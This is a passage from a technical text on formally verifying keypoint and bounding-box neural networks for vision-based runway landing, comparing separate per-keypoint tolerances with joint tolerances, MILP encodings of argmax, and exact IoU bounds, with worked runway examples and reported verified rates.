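A keypoint can change cells without really moving. With argmax, a corner that lies close to the border between two cells can switch from one to the other after a tiny disturbance. Suppose a disturbance can shift the network's underlying estimate of each coordinate by 1% of a cell. A coordinate then changes cell if it lies within 1% of either border, which has a chance of about 2%. Sixteen keypoints have 32 coordinates, and if their positions within the cells are independent, the chance that at least one can change is

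1 − 0.98³² ≈ 48%

A shift of about a third of a pixel in the original photograph would violate the specification on nearly half of all images. A network with a soft-argmax readout would fail on practically all of them, because its coordinates are continuous and any disturbance changes them slightly. Even on undisturbed images, the three soft-argmax networks that Valentin and colleagues tested had average errors of 0.5 to 0.8 pixels.

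The next tolerance that Boeing's heatmap allows is one cell, or about 36 original pixels. In the runway example, a one-cell change in the gap between the runway's ends corresponds to 64 metres sideways at 2,000 metres. *Heatmap Regression via Randomized Rounding* (2020) proves more generally that the largest rounding error grows in proportion to how much the heatmap shrinks the image. A useful tolerance therefore needs a finer heatmap and a way to decide how many of its pixels each keypoint may move.

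### Fitting a box inside the polytope

Luo and colleagues derive these limits from the pose tolerance. The previous section converted that tolerance into a polytope of allowed keypoint errors, A δv ≤ b, where A stands for the product P M. To make the limits independent of each other, they look for a box inside the polytope, in which each coordinate j has its own limit dⱼ:

|δvⱼ| ≤ dⱼ

Row i of the polytope requires that Σⱼ Aᵢⱼ δvⱼ stay at or below bᵢ. Within the box, this sum is largest when every error has its full size and the same sign as its coefficient, so that nothing cancels. The box therefore fits inside the polytope exactly when

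Σⱼ |Aᵢⱼ| dⱼ ≤ bᵢ for every row i

*Largest Inscribed Rectangles in Geometric Convex Sets* (Behroozi, 2019) gives a more general form of this condition that also covers boxes not centred on zero.

In the runway example, the 5-metre sideways allowance became a limit of 2.8 pixels on the gap between the midpoints of the near and far ends. Each midpoint is the average of two corners, so each corner's horizontal error enters the gap with a coefficient of ½ or −½. If the roll is known, the condition is

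½ (d₁ + d₂ + d₃ + d₄) ≤ 2.8

and with equal limits each corner gets 1.4 pixels. The limits don't have to be equal. Giving the two near corners 2 pixels each and the two far corners 0.8 also satisfies the condition, and might suit a network that has trouble with tyre marks around the near end.

Luo and colleagues measure errors from the true keypoints. With errors measured this way, the limit on the gap was 5 pixels, which gives each corner a tolerance of 2.5 pixels.

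### Dividing the allowance

Many boxes fit, and Luo and colleagues choose the one that maximises

w₁ · (product of all dⱼ) + w₂ · (smallest dⱼ)

with w₁ = 1 and w₂ = 5. The product measures the volume of the box, and the second term is meant to keep any one limit from becoming very small. Their 23 keypoints have 46 coordinates. Limits of 2 pixels each already give a product of about 70 trillion, so in practice the second term has hardly any influence.

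The largest box is not necessarily the most useful one. If the camera has to supply the roll as well, the sideways limit in the runway example depends on all eight corner coordinates. With a single limit like this one, the volume is largest when every coordinate uses an equal share of the allowance, here 5/8 of a metre:

| Coordinate | Sideways error per pixel | Equal limits | Largest box |
|---|---|---|---|
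| Horizontal, all four corners | 0.9 m | 0.50 px | 0.69 px |
| Vertical, near corners | 2.25 m | 0.50 px | 0.28 px |
| Vertical, far corners | 1.0 m | 0.50 px | 0.63 px |

The largest box has almost twice the volume of the box with equal limits. It would accept a network whose errors reach 0.6 pixels horizontally and 0.2 vertically, which the equal limits reject. But it would reject a network whose errors reach 0.4 pixels in every direction, which the equal limits accept, because it allows the near corners to move only 0.28 pixels vertically. A designer who knows roughly how far each coordinate moves under disturbance can do better than either box by setting the limits in proportion to those movements.

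Luo and colleagues also restrict the limits to whole pixels, which matters for a distant runway. The 1.4 pixels become 1, with enough left over to give a single corner 2. Every limit in the table is below 1, and any whole-pixel box must give at least one of the eight coordinates a limit of zero. The product and the smallest limit are then both zero whatever the other limits are, so the formula doesn't distinguish a good division from a bad one. The restriction matters less at 500 metres, where the 16.7-pixel limit on the gap gives each corner 8 whole pixels if the roll is known.

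The tolerances are measured in heatmap pixels, so the network has to receive the image at nearly full resolution. On Boeing's heatmap, 8 pixels of the original image cover less than a quarter of a cell, so the limit becomes zero movement.

### Turning the box into classes

Most verification tools are designed for classifiers, so Luo and colleagues turn the box into a classification problem. They replace the last step of the network, which reads a coordinate from the heatmap, with a simpler one:

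1. For a keypoint with limit d, cover its heatmap with patches 2d + 1 pixels wide, placed so that the true keypoint lies at the centre of one patch. (If the horizontal and vertical limits differ, the patches are rectangles.)
2. Average the scores within each patch, an operation known as average pooling.
3. Treat each patch as a class, and require the patch around the true keypoint to have the highest average.

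The third step is a list of linear conditions that any classifier verification tool accepts. The list is also much shorter than the exact condition for argmax, which needed 12,495 alternatives of 49 inequalities each for a 7 × 7 window on a 112 × 112 heatmap. Dividing the same heatmap into 7 × 7 patches that line up with its edges gives 256 classes, so the list has only 255 inequalities.

Luo and colleagues prove that results about this substitute network carry over to the real one, and vice versa, assuming that the heatmap after the softmax has a single peak and is symmetric about the horizontal and vertical lines through it. Argmax and soft-argmax then give the same coordinate. If the true patch has the highest score, that coordinate is within d of the true keypoint, so the substitute is sound. The converse also holds, so it is complete.

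The proof uses the fact that when the scores decrease evenly from a single peak, the patch whose centre is nearest to the peak has the highest average. The centres of neighbouring patches are 2d + 1 pixels apart, so the line halfway between them is d + ½ pixels from the true keypoint. The true patch therefore has the highest average as long as the peak is at most d whole pixels from the true keypoint.

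### When the heatmap is not symmetric

Suppose a heatmap has 90% of its weight at column 50, where the corner really is, and 10% at column 90. Argmax gives 50. Soft-argmax gives

0.9 × 50 + 0.1 × 90 = 54

With a limit of 1 pixel, the patch around column 50 is selected, and the substitute network passes. If the real network uses soft-argmax, its output is wrong by 4 pixels. If the heatmaps of both near corners look like this, the gap between the runway's ends changes by 4 pixels. At 2,000 metres, the estimated position is then wrong by 7 metres sideways, which exceeds the 5-metre limit the certificate was meant to guarantee.

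Argmax can also pick a cell outside the true patch. In one dimension, with patches of three cells, suppose the true patch has scores of 6, 6 and 6, and another has 1, 9 and 1. The true patch wins on average score, but argmax picks the 9 in the other patch.

Even a clean single peak can break the assumption when it is away from the centre of the heatmap. *Bias-Compensated Integral Regression for Human Pose Estimation* (2023) explains that softmax gives some weight to every cell, including empty background, which pulls the soft-argmax coordinate towards the centre. If 95% of the weight is at column 20 of a 100-column heatmap and the other 5% is spread evenly, soft-argmax gives 21.5. That error alone exceeds the 1.4 pixels from the runway example. The network can learn to compensate by placing the peak further out, but argmax and soft-argmax still disagree.

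Luo and colleagues checked the assumption on heatmaps from 3,000 seed images and 4,000 disturbed ones. They measured the skewness, the distances from the mean to the median and to the peak, and the interquartile range (the width of the middle half of the weight). Skewness was close to zero, and they judged the other three measures small relative to the heatmap's 256 pixels. But the errors have to be small relative to the tolerance. Only the skewness would stand out in the example with two peaks, because the median is at the peak, the interquartile range is zero, and the 4 pixels between mean and peak are only 1.6% of 256.

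The check has two other weaknesses. It used the larger of the paper's two networks, a ResNet-18, while most of the verification results come from the smaller one. It also covered only a sample of images, but the theorems require the assumption to hold for every image in the input set, including the worst ones, which are the most likely to produce a second peak.

A network can produce two peaks when an image shows more than one runway. In the LARD 2.0 dataset, about 64% of the images come from airports with parallel runways, and two or three runways can appear in one image. For these airports, *Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System* describes painting a small coloured square into the corner of the image to indicate which runway the network should use. If a disturbance makes the network's choice of runway less certain, the weight may split between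 the same corner of two runways.

The training method also matters. Training a network to match a heatmap with a Gaussian bump directly rewards a symmetric peak. *Localization with Sampling-Argmax* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2021) points out that training on the soft-argmax coordinate constrains only the heatmap's average position, not its shape. Networks trained this second way are therefore less likely to satisfy the assumption, and their output depends on it most.

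A designer can avoid the assumption by using a stricter condition. Take a 112 × 112 heatmap, and require the score of the true cell to exceed the score of every cell more than one cell away by at least 15.1. The softmax then gives all those distant cells together at most 0.35% of the weight. Even if all of it were 111 columns away, soft-argmax would be wrong by at most

0.9965 × 1 + 0.0035 × 111 ≈ 1.4 cells

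This is again a list of linear inequalities, now 12,535 of them, and it is sound for a heatmap of any shape. It is also very demanding, because each distant cell's weight must be at least 3.6 million times smaller than the true cell's. A network would probably have to be trained specifically to meet it.

### What the tool could prove

Luo and colleagues tested their method on the same pictures of parked airliners as before. The smaller network has about 657,000 parameters and takes 64 × 64 images, so each of its pixels covers about 30 × 19 pixels of the original photograph. The base tolerance was again 10 degrees for each rotation and 4, 4 and 20 metres along the three axes. They chose 200 seed images and built each input set from blends of the seed and altered copies. In one group of tests, each altered copy had a person, vehicle or other object pasted into it. The table gives the verified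 rate, which is the share of cases the tool proved among those where the seed image itself gave an acceptable pose:

| Disturbance | Base tolerance | 1.5 times the base |
|---|---|---|
| Objects beside the airliner, 2 altered copies | 55.0% | 88.5% |
| Objects beside the airliner, 4 altered copies | 55.3% | 85.5% |
| Objects overlapping it, 2 altered copies | 42.2% | 74.1% |
| Objects overlapping it, 4 altered copies | 28.0% | 50.4% |
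| Brightness, ±2 steps out of 255 | 56.0% | 88.5% |
| Contrast, ±1% | 56.0% | 87.4% |
| Contrast, ±0.05% | 57.0% | 91.5% |

In the last row, a contrast change of 0.05% alters even the brightest pixel by only about an eighth of one intensity step, so the input set contains practically nothing except the seed image. The tool still failed to prove 43% of the cases at the base tolerance. The disturbance is probably too small to explain this. More likely, many seed images already had at least one keypoint outside its own limit, or very close to it, although the pose was acceptable because the errors partly cancelled. At this tolerance, the verified rate depends more on the network's accuracy on undisturbed images than on its robustness.

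Objects in front of the airliner are a real test of robustness, and the rate for them falls as the number of altered copies grows. But the input sets are milder than they sound, because the weights in a blend add up to 1. An image with one vehicle at full strength therefore contains none of the others, and an image with two shows both as partly transparent.

The method also works on a larger network, a ResNet-18 with about 12 million parameters, six times as many as Boeing's U-Net. Luo and colleagues added 3 × 3 squares of random pixels to its input images and used 1.5 times the base tolerance. The tool proved the network robust in 93.5% of cases with the squares away from the airliner and 94.0% with the squares on keypoints. The average time rose from about 5 minutes to 26.

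These tolerances are very loose for a landing. The 4-metre tolerance applies to the translation t in camera coordinates, not to the aircraft's position relative to the runway, so it is not comparable to the 5-metre sideways allowance from the landing budget. At 2,000 metres, a heading error of 10 degrees shifts the estimated position by about 350 metres even if t is exactly right. At 1.5 times the base tolerance, where the verified rates approach 90%, the heading error may reach 15 degrees.

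When Luo and Liu ran the method again at half the base tolerance, with objects beside the airliner, it proved none of the 198 cases, although tests of 100 random blends from each input set had found no violation. Much of the problem comes from the box, which limits each keypoint separately. When Luo and colleagues drew random pose errors within the base tolerance and calculated where the keypoints would appear, only about 31 in a million gave keypoint errors that all fitted in the box. An acceptable change of pose usually moves many keypoints together, by more than their separate limits allow. In the runway example, shifting all four corners by 10 pixels in the same direction leaves the gap unchanged and does not affect the sideways estimate, but it is about seven times each corner's 1.4-pixel limit.

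## Setting one joint tolerance for all keypoints

Suppose a disturbance moves all four runway corners 3 pixels to the right in the image. In the running example, with the aircraft 2,000 metres out and a focal length of 2,000 pixels, the camera direction estimated by PnP is then wrong by 0.09 degrees, but the estimated sideways position stays correct. If the near corners instead move 3 pixels to the right and the far corners 3 pixels to the left, the horizontal offset between the near and far corners changes by 6 pixels. The estimated position is then wrong by 11 metres, more than twice the 5-metre allowance.

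Every corner moves by 3 pixels in both cases, so no set of separate limits can accept the harmless error and reject the harmful one. Limits of 3 pixels accept both, and the 1.4 pixels from the previous section reject both. A joint tolerance limits the combination instead. If the roll is known, it is

|s₁ − s₂| ≤ 2.8

where s₁ and s₂ are the sideways errors of the midpoints of the near and far ends. The left side is 0 in the first case and 6 in the second. Even with a cap of 10 pixels on each midpoint, this condition accepts 13 times as large an area of error pairs as limits of 1.4 pixels do.

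The harmful error is also hard to notice in flight. The moved corners are almost exactly where they would appear if the aircraft were 11 metres further to one side and its heading differed by 0.22 degrees, so they show almost none of the mismatch with the runway's known shape that Bruvik and colleagues use to detect faults.

Which errors are harmful depends on what PnP has to estimate. The table gives the sideways position error in the example:

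| Corner errors | PnP estimates the orientation | Other sensors supply the orientation |
|---|---|---|
| All corners 3 pixels right | 0 m | 3.6 m |
| Near corners 3 pixels right, far corners 3 pixels left | 10.8 m | 1.4 m |

When the orientation is supplied, PnP can fit a sideways shift only by changing the aircraft's estimated position, so the ranking reverses. The joint limit becomes |0.84 s₁ + 0.37 s₂| ≤ 5. A designer who adds inertial heading therefore has to derive a new joint tolerance, because the old one would accept errors that exceed the new limit.

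### Searching for a violation

In March 2026, Luo and Liu published a method for verifying joint tolerances. It uses the full polytope of keypoint errors that the pose tolerance allows, A δv ≤ b, without shrinking it to a box. The method describes a violation as a mixed-integer linear program, a list of linear conditions in which some of the unknowns must be whole numbers. A solver then either finds values that meet all the conditions or proves that none exist.

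The first conditions describe the heatmaps. A verification tool pushes the input set through the network and returns a zonotope, which is a polytope written as a centre C plus fixed patterns G with adjustable weights:

Z = C + Σ a_g G_g, with −1 ≤ a_g ≤ 1

Z holds the heatmaps of all the keypoints, and each weight can change several of them at once. For example, if a change of light moves all four corners to the right, one weight can represent that movement. A joint tolerance needs these shared weights because, with only a separate range for each score, the solver could combine near corners from one image with far corners from another and report a violation that no single image causes.

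The next conditions place the keypoint errors outside the polytope. This requires at least one row of A δv ≤ b to fail, so each row i gets a variable rᵢ that is either 0 or 1:

Σ rᵢ ≥ 1

Aᵢ δv ≥ bᵢ + ε − Bᵢ (1 − rᵢ)

When rᵢ is 1, the last term is zero and the errors must exceed limit i by at least ε, which Luo and Liu set to one millionth. When rᵢ is 0, the constant Bᵢ is large enough that the inequality holds for any errors that fit inside the image.

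The solver also has to connect these errors to heatmap cells. For each keypoint k, exactly one cell j gets Δⱼₖ = 1, and it must be the cell at the true position plus the error. The score of that cell is

zₖ = Σⱼ Δⱼₖ Zⱼₖ

which multiplies two unknowns, and a linear program does not allow that. Luo and Liu replace each product with a new variable Ẑ. If the cell's score can range from l to u, four inequalities pin Ẑ down:

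lΔ ≤ Ẑ ≤ uΔ

Z − u(1 − Δ) ≤ Ẑ ≤ Z − l(1 − Δ)

For Δ = 0 the first line forces Ẑ to be 0, and for Δ = 1 the second forces it to equal Z.

Finally, the chosen cell has to be the one that argmax would pick:

zₖ ≥ Zⱼₖ for every in-bound cell j

A cell is in-bound if at least one acceptable combination of errors puts keypoint k there. Comparing with these cells alone is enough. If a cell outside this group scored even higher, argmax would pick it, and the heatmaps would still violate the tolerance wherever the other keypoints were.

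The check is sound, meaning that if the solver proves the program has no solution, no image in the input set breaks the tolerance. Suppose some image did. Its heatmaps would lie in the zonotope, its keypoint errors would lie outside the polytope, and each of its peaks would score at least as high as every other cell in the same heatmap. These values meet all the program's conditions, so the program would have a solution.

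A solution does not prove a violation, because the zonotope also contains heatmaps that no image in the set produces. If the tool records which of the zonotope's weights come from the input set, a designer can rebuild the corresponding image and run the network on it. If the output violates the tolerance, the violation is real. Otherwise the case stays unknown. The toolbox that Luo and Liu used can also split the input set and analyse the smaller parts, which usually gives tighter zonotopes.

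The program encodes argmax exactly, so this proof doesn't need the single symmetric peak that the separate method assumes. But it does assume that the network computes with exact arithmetic, and *No Soundness in the Real World* (Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity, 2025) shows that such a proof may not hold for the deployed network, whose arithmetic is rounded.

### Pruning the program

The full program is large because the airliner study uses 23 heatmaps of 64 × 64 cells, and each of the 94,208 cells has its own variable Δ. But most cells can never contain the peak. Luo and Liu drop a cell if its highest possible score is no higher than the lowest possible score of some in-bound cell.

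The paper illustrates this with two keypoints, each on its own 3 × 3 heatmap. The true positions are the centre and the top-left corner, and the four coordinate errors must add up to between −1 and 1. Of the 81 possible pairs of positions, 30 meet this condition, while the separate limits used for comparison accept only 3. In one scenario, the centre cell of the first heatmap always scores at least −2 and no other cell there can exceed −4.9, so pruning leaves only the centre cell. Pruning also leaves only the true cell in the second heatmap. All four coordinate errors must then be zero, which is inside the polytope, so no violation exists and the solver has very little left to compute.

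In the airliner study, at the base tolerance and with four objects added beside the aircraft, pruning cut the average number of 0-or-1 variables from about 94,200 to 53, or little more than two per keypoint. With objects overlapping the aircraft, an average of 818 remained, and the number varied widely between images.

The program might not be much larger for landing images. Four corners on 224 × 224 heatmaps have 200,704 cells, about twice as many as the airliner problem before pruning. Computing a tight zonotope for a network that takes images of that size is the harder part, and loose score ranges leave more cells that might contain the peak.

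### What the joint tolerance gained

Luo and Liu used the earlier study's pictures of parked airliners and the smaller of its two networks. They again drew 200 seed images and multiplied the base tolerance by a tolerance factor. At a factor of 0.1, the limits are 1 degree for each rotation and 0.4, 0.4 and 2 metres along the three axes. The simplest input set consists of blends of the seed image and a single copy with one object pasted in beside the aircraft.

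| Tolerance factor | Seed images counted | Proved, joint tolerance | Proved, separate tolerances | Passed testing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 200 | 99.5% | 47.5% | 100% |
| 0.5 | 198 | 99.0% | 0% | 100% |
| 0.2 | 190 | 71.6% | 0% | 100% |
| 0.1 | 97 | 10.3% | 0% | 88.7% |

Both columns of proofs are for the same network, so the separate method's low rates are a poor measure of the network's robustness. At half the base tolerance, that method proved nothing even for contrast changes of ±0.05%, which hardly alter the image.

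It isn't clear how much of the gain comes from the joint tolerance, because the new method also replaces the old one's averaged patches with an exact description of argmax. Running the new program with a box as its tolerance would separate the two effects, but Luo and Liu do not report that test.

Objects that overlap the aircraft are a harder test:

| Tolerance factor | 1 object, proved | 4 objects, proved | 4 objects, passed testing |
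|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 95.4% | 51.6% | 100% |
| 0.5 | 93.3% | 46.8% | 100% |
| 0.2 | 64.2% | 20.9% | 89.0% |
| 0.1 | 6.2% | 1.9% | 67.9% |

With four objects beside the aircraft, the tool still proved 97.0% at the base tolerance. Luo and Liu conclude that the network concentrates on the aircraft and is more vulnerable to changes there. However, the comparison between one object and four is imperfect because the sets of pictures differ. They placed 20 objects at random on each picture. At least one object touched the aircraft in 196 pictures, but at least four did in only 126. Those 126 probably show the aircraft larger than average, which may itself affect the result.

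The joint method can be faster than the separate method when the tolerance is tight. With one object beside the aircraft, the joint method took an average of 12 seconds per seed image at the base tolerance, and the separate method took 8. At a tenth of that tolerance, the joint method took 9 seconds and the separate method took 26. A tight tolerance makes it easy for the joint method's solver to find a solution, real or spurious, and stop. In the separate method, it makes the patches smaller, so there are more classes to compare. With four overlapping objects at the base tolerance, the joint method took 231 seconds and the separate method took 66.

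These times are acceptable for checks before a system enters service. Checking the roughly 110,000 images in LARD 2.0 on one such server would take about 15 days at 12 seconds per image and nearly ten months at 231 seconds. Larger networks would take longer.

### How to read a verified rate

A verified rate of 99.5% means that the tool proved the tolerance holds for every blend in the input set for 199 of 200 seed images, not that the network is right 99.5% of the time.

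The robustness rate excludes seed images on which the network's errors are unacceptable before any disturbance. At a factor of 0.1, the errors were acceptable on only 97 of the 200 undisturbed images, and the tool proved robustness for 10 of those. Counting all 200 images lowers the rate from 10.3% to 5%. At a factor of 0.2, it lowers the rate from 71.6% to 68%.

Computing the verified rate only over the seed images on which a network is acceptable can make a worse network look better. Suppose one network is acceptable on 190 of 200 seed images and a tool proves robustness for 133 of them, a verified rate of 70%. Another is acceptable on 100 and the tool proves robustness for 80, a rate of 80%. The second has the higher rate even though the first has proofs for 53 more images. A report on a landing network should therefore give the total number of seed images, the number on which the network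 is acceptable, and the number proved robust.

Studies can differ even in what they count as acceptable. Luo and colleagues counted seed images with an acceptable pose, while Luo and Liu counted those with acceptable keypoint errors. With two objects beside the aircraft, the separate method's rate at the base tolerance was 55.0% in the first study and 52.5% in the second. The random choice of images may also explain part of the difference.

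The true proportion of images on which the network is robust lies between the verified rate and the testing rate. Luo and Liu tested 100 random blends for each seed image and counted the image as passing if every blend stayed within the tolerance. The testing rate can only overestimate robustness. Even if all 100 blends pass, up to 3% of the possible blends could still fail, at 95% confidence.

The testing rate is closer to the true rate when the input set has fewer dimensions. With one added object, the blends form a line from the seed image to the altered copy, and 100 random points cover that line densely. The 88.7% at the tightest tolerance is therefore probably close to the true rate, which would mean the verification tool missed most of the robust cases. With four objects, the blends fill a four-dimensional region, which 100 points barely cover. The gap between 51.6% and 100% in the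 overlapping case could therefore come from a loose zonotope, failures that the sampling missed, or both.

The contrast test also suggests that the tool is the main limit at tight tolerances. With a change of only ±0.05% and a factor of 0.1, the tool proved 11.3% of cases, hardly more than with an added object, while 94.8% passed testing. The few real failures probably come from keypoints near the border between two cells, where argmax can jump from one cell to the other. To prove a case, the tool has to rule out harmful jumps among all 23 keypoints, and slightly enlarged score ranges are enough to prevent a proof.

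Resolution matters too, because the network takes 64 × 64 images and the specification gives the true keypoints as whole cells, each about 30 original pixels wide. A keypoint that the network puts in the correct cell counts as having no error, even though its true position may be up to 15 original pixels from the cell's centre. In the runway example, rounding by that much in opposite directions at the two ends would change the gap by 30 pixels, which corresponds to a sideways error of 54 metres, and the proof would not cover this error. With a crop whose cells are 1.6 original pixels wide, rounding still accounts for up to 2.9 metres of the 9-metre tolerance against the true position. The designer has to subtract this amount from the tolerance before deriving the polytope.

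### Networks without heatmaps

The method applies to networks that read keypoints from heatmaps with argmax. It does not cover soft-argmax.

A joint tolerance is simpler to state for a network that outputs coordinates directly. Each row of A δv ≤ b is already a linear condition on the network's outputs, so ordinary verification tools accept it, and the program needs no variables for choosing cells.

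The software usually still has to make one discrete choice, which is which detection to use. In the pipeline that Theau and Ducoffe describe, the network proposes several detections, each with its own corners and a confidence score, and the software keeps the one with the highest confidence. A disturbance can leave every detection's corners almost unchanged and still make the software switch to another detection, perhaps of a parallel runway. The specification must therefore require acceptable corners for every detection that could end up with the highest confidence.

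### The remaining step to pose

The proof covers the keypoint errors but not the pose, because the polytope still comes from the linear approximation of PnP.

A joint tolerance depends on that approximation more than separate limits do. Separate limits form a box, which usually occupies a small part of the polytope, where errors are modest. The joint tolerance allows any error in the polytope, including large errors that cancel in the linear map but may not cancel in the real solver. Luo and colleagues checked the approximation on 15 million samples, all from the corners of boxes, so their check provides little evidence of its accuracy in the rest of the polytope.

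Capping each keypoint's error, as suggested earlier, reduces this risk, and the cap can be much looser than a separate tolerance. For four corners, upper and lower limits on both coordinates add 16 rows to the polytope, and the program handles them like any others.

A designer could also avoid the linear map by considering every pose consistent with the verified keypoint errors. *Domain-Aware Conformal Prediction for Trustworthy Spacecraft Pose Estimation under Sim-to-Real Shift* does this with a disk around each detected keypoint.

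As that 2026 paper explains, the true keypoints all lie in their disks if and only if the true pose is one that projects every keypoint into its disk. This holds whichever solver the system uses.

Such a set of poses is easier to handle with separate limits. Shaikewitz and colleagues could make their limits linear by multiplying each by its keypoint's depth. A joint limit combines keypoints at different depths, so clearing the fractions requires multiplying by all the depths, which gives a polynomial of degree 4 for four corners and 23 for the airliner. Although a joint tolerance is easier to prove in pixels, it is therefore harder to convert rigorously into a pose.

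In *Perception with Guarantees*, Ladner, Shoukry and Althoff (2026) keep the linear map but add a guaranteed bound on its error. They divide the possible poses into boxes and compute where each corner of a runway marking could appear in the image from each box. Given an image, they discard the boxes that do not fit the image and trim the others with linear inequalities, which they loosen by the bound on the linearisation error. Their method works directly on black-and-white images, without a keypoint network. But the theorem behind the trimming applies to any polytope of outputs, so a designer could treat all the corners as one output and apply a joint tolerance.

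In 100 simulated landing images, the true pose was always inside the computed set. With the runway number as the target, the set took up an average of 0.16% of the volume of possible poses. If the set shrank equally in all six pose dimensions, it would still span about a third of each range, or 34 metres of the 100-metre sideways range. Smaller boxes would reduce the linearisation error, but the number of boxes grows quickly in six dimensions.

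## Specifying bounding boxes: IoU, edge position and containment

The keypoint proofs in the last two sections start from a fixed image that shows the runway at a useful size. In a pipeline like Daedalean's, that image is a crop around the detector's box. A disturbance can move the box, so that the keypoint network receives a crop that its proof didn't cover. The detector therefore needs its own specification, and how far the box may move should depend on what the crop has to contain. Most published work uses a general measure of overlap instead.

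### Bounding the overlap

Let A be the area of the predicted box, G the area of the true box and I the area they share. The intersection over union (IoU) is

IoU = I / (A + G − I)

which is 1 for identical boxes and 0 for boxes that don't touch. Cohen, Ducoffe and colleagues (2024), in *Verification for Object Detection*, require that for every image in the input set, the highest-scoring box has an IoU of at least t with the true box. They call this stability, but because the reference value is the true box, it also tests accuracy. They assume that the disturbance leaves the runway where it is in the image.

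Verification tools can usually give an interval for each edge of the predicted box. The IoU is harder to verify because it takes maxima and minima of edge positions, multiplies lengths and then divides. Multiplying the requirement IoU ≥ t by the denominator removes the division and gives (1 + t) I ≥ t (A + G), where I is the area of the intersection, A is the area of the predicted box and G is the area of the true box. This condition still isn't linear, because I and A are each products of two unknown lengths.

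Ordinary interval arithmetic bounds each operation separately. If I lies between I_min and I_max, and A between A_min and A_max, then

I_min / (G + A_max − I_min) ≤ IoU ≤ I_max / (G + A_min − I_max)

(The formula printed by Cohen and colleagues adds the shared area in the denominator instead of subtracting it. A perfect box would then score only 1/3, and no box could ever pass a threshold of 0.5. Some boxes did pass in their tests, so their code presumably uses the correct signs.)

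Take a distant runway whose true box is 10 pixels wide and 7 high, and let each edge of the predicted box be wrong by up to 1 pixel. The smallest possible box is 8 × 5 and the largest 12 × 9, so I is at least 40 and A at most 108. The lower bound is

40 / (70 + 108 − 40) = 0.29

This is far too pessimistic, because it combines the shared area of the smallest box with the total area of the largest.

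Cohen and colleagues avoid this by showing that the IoU always rises as an edge moves towards its true position, wherever the other edges are. The lowest value must therefore occur with every edge at one end of its interval. Four edges with two ends each give 16 boxes, and the lowest IoU among them is the exact bound. (If the left edge could reach the right one, or the bottom the top, the box can collapse and the bound is 0.) In the example, the worst of the 16 is the 8 × 5 box:

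40 / 70 = 0.57

The smallest possible box doesn't always have the lowest IoU. Suppose the true box is 10 pixels wide, and the predicted box has exact top and bottom edges, a left edge 1 to 3 pixels too far right, and a right edge 0 to 2 pixels too far right. The smallest predicted box has an IoU of 0.70, but the one with both edges as far right as possible has an IoU of 0.58.

### One threshold, different pixel errors

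If each edge of the 10 × 7 box can be wrong by 1.5 pixels instead of 1, the worst IoU falls from 0.57 to 0.40. A closer runway with a 32 × 22 box hardly notices the difference:

| | 10 × 7 box | 32 × 22 box |
|---|---|---|
| Worst IoU, edges wrong by up to 1 pixel | 0.57 | 0.85 |
| Worst IoU, edges wrong by up to 1.5 pixels | 0.40 | 0.78 |
| Largest edge error that keeps the IoU at 0.5 | 1.2 px | 3.8 px |
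| Largest edge error that ordinary bounds can certify at 0.5 | 0.5 px | 1.7 px |

In both cases, an IoU threshold of 0.5 allows each edge to be wrong by about 12% of the box's width, so it allows fewer pixels of error when the runway is further away. This is reasonable if the crop also scales with the box, but it makes IoU a poor way to compare a detector's stability at different distances.

Cohen and colleagues found that a brightness change of 0.002 could reduce the IoU to 0.34 when the aircraft was far from the runway. They attribute this to the network's instability at long range, but some of the effect comes from how IoU scales with box size. Edge errors of 1.7 pixels reduce the IoU of the 10 × 7 box to 0.34, but the same errors on the 32 × 22 box leave it at 0.76.

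A limit on each edge's position is simpler to verify than a limit on IoU. "Every edge within 1.2 pixels of its true position" is eight linear inequalities, and for the 10 × 7 box it guarantees an IoU of about 0.5. It is stricter than an IoU threshold of 0.5, since it rejects a box shifted 2 pixels sideways, whose IoU is 0.67.

### What the first runway tests proved

Cohen and colleagues tested a small network on 40 synthetic images of approaches to Reykjavík's domestic airport, taken from about 600 to 2,000 metres out. The images were 256 × 256 pixels and the true boxes covered between 70 and 706 pixels, so the two boxes above are close to the extremes. The table gives the share of cases certified at a threshold of 0.5, using the tightest of three methods for bounding the network's output:

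| Disturbance | Size | Ordinary IoU bounds | Exact IoU bounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| White noise | 0.0004 | 25.0% | 97.2% |
| White noise | 0.0006 | 2.8% | 75.0% |
| White noise | 0.0008 | 0% | 27.8% |
| Brightness | 0.004 | 77.8% | 94.4% |
| Brightness | 0.008 | 11.1% | 66.7% |
| Contrast | 0.01 | 69.1% | 82.5% |
| Contrast | 0.03 | 13.4% | 38.1% |

The network is the same in both columns, so the increase from 25.0% to 97.2% comes entirely from calculating the IoU bound exactly. This calculation takes almost no time compared with bounding the network's output, but it helps only if the edge intervals are tight. When a faster, looser method was used to bound the network's output, the exact IoU bound certified 8.3% of cases at the smallest noise level. With plain interval arithmetic throughout the network, it certified none.

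The disturbances are tiny. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, noise of 0.0004 is a tenth of the smallest step between pixel values in an ordinary digital image. The noise and brightness percentages fit a total of 36 images rather than 40, perhaps because the network had failed on four before any disturbance. The contrast percentages fit neither total, so they aren't directly comparable with the rest.

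The network outputs a single box as four numbers, without a score. The tests therefore didn't cover the part of the property about the highest-scoring box, and the theorem assumes that the same candidate scores highest throughout the input set. *Formal Verification of Deep Neural Networks for Object Detection* (Elboher, Raviv and colleagues, 2024) instead builds the IoU calculation into the network as extra layers, so that existing tools can process it. The maxima, minima and division in that calculation again lead to loose bounds, according to *IoUCert* (Brückner, Mercado and colleagues, 2026), which was the first to verify realistic detectors with many candidates.

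### Detectors with many candidate boxes

A YOLO network proposes hundreds or thousands of boxes. In the versions that Brückner and colleagues study, each proposal starts from an anchor box with a preset shape and position. The network outputs offsets, and fixed formulas turn these into the proposed box's centre, width and height.

Converting these into separate intervals for the four edges loses information. Suppose the centre of the 10 × 7 box can be wrong by half a pixel in each direction, and the width and height by 1 pixel each. Each edge can then be wrong by 1 pixel, and the 16-box method gives a worst IoU of 0.57. But the two vertical edges can't both move inwards by 1 pixel, because the box would then be 8 pixels wide and the width is at least 9. The true worst IoU is 0.77.

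Brückner and colleagues keep the limits on centre and size as limits on the sums and differences of edge positions. The lowest IoU can then occur at more places, including points where an edge of the predicted box lines up with an edge of the true one. They list 13 possibilities for each axis, which gives 169 combinations across both axes, and prove that the highest and lowest IoU occur among these combinations.

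They also account for changes in the ranking. If one box's score can range from 0.5 to 0.9 and another's from 0.7 to 0.8, either could rank first. Their tool keeps every box whose highest possible score is at least the largest guaranteed score of any box, and certifies the image only if all of these boxes are acceptable. When it cannot decide a case, it can also split it into smaller ones, as Venus does for keypoints.

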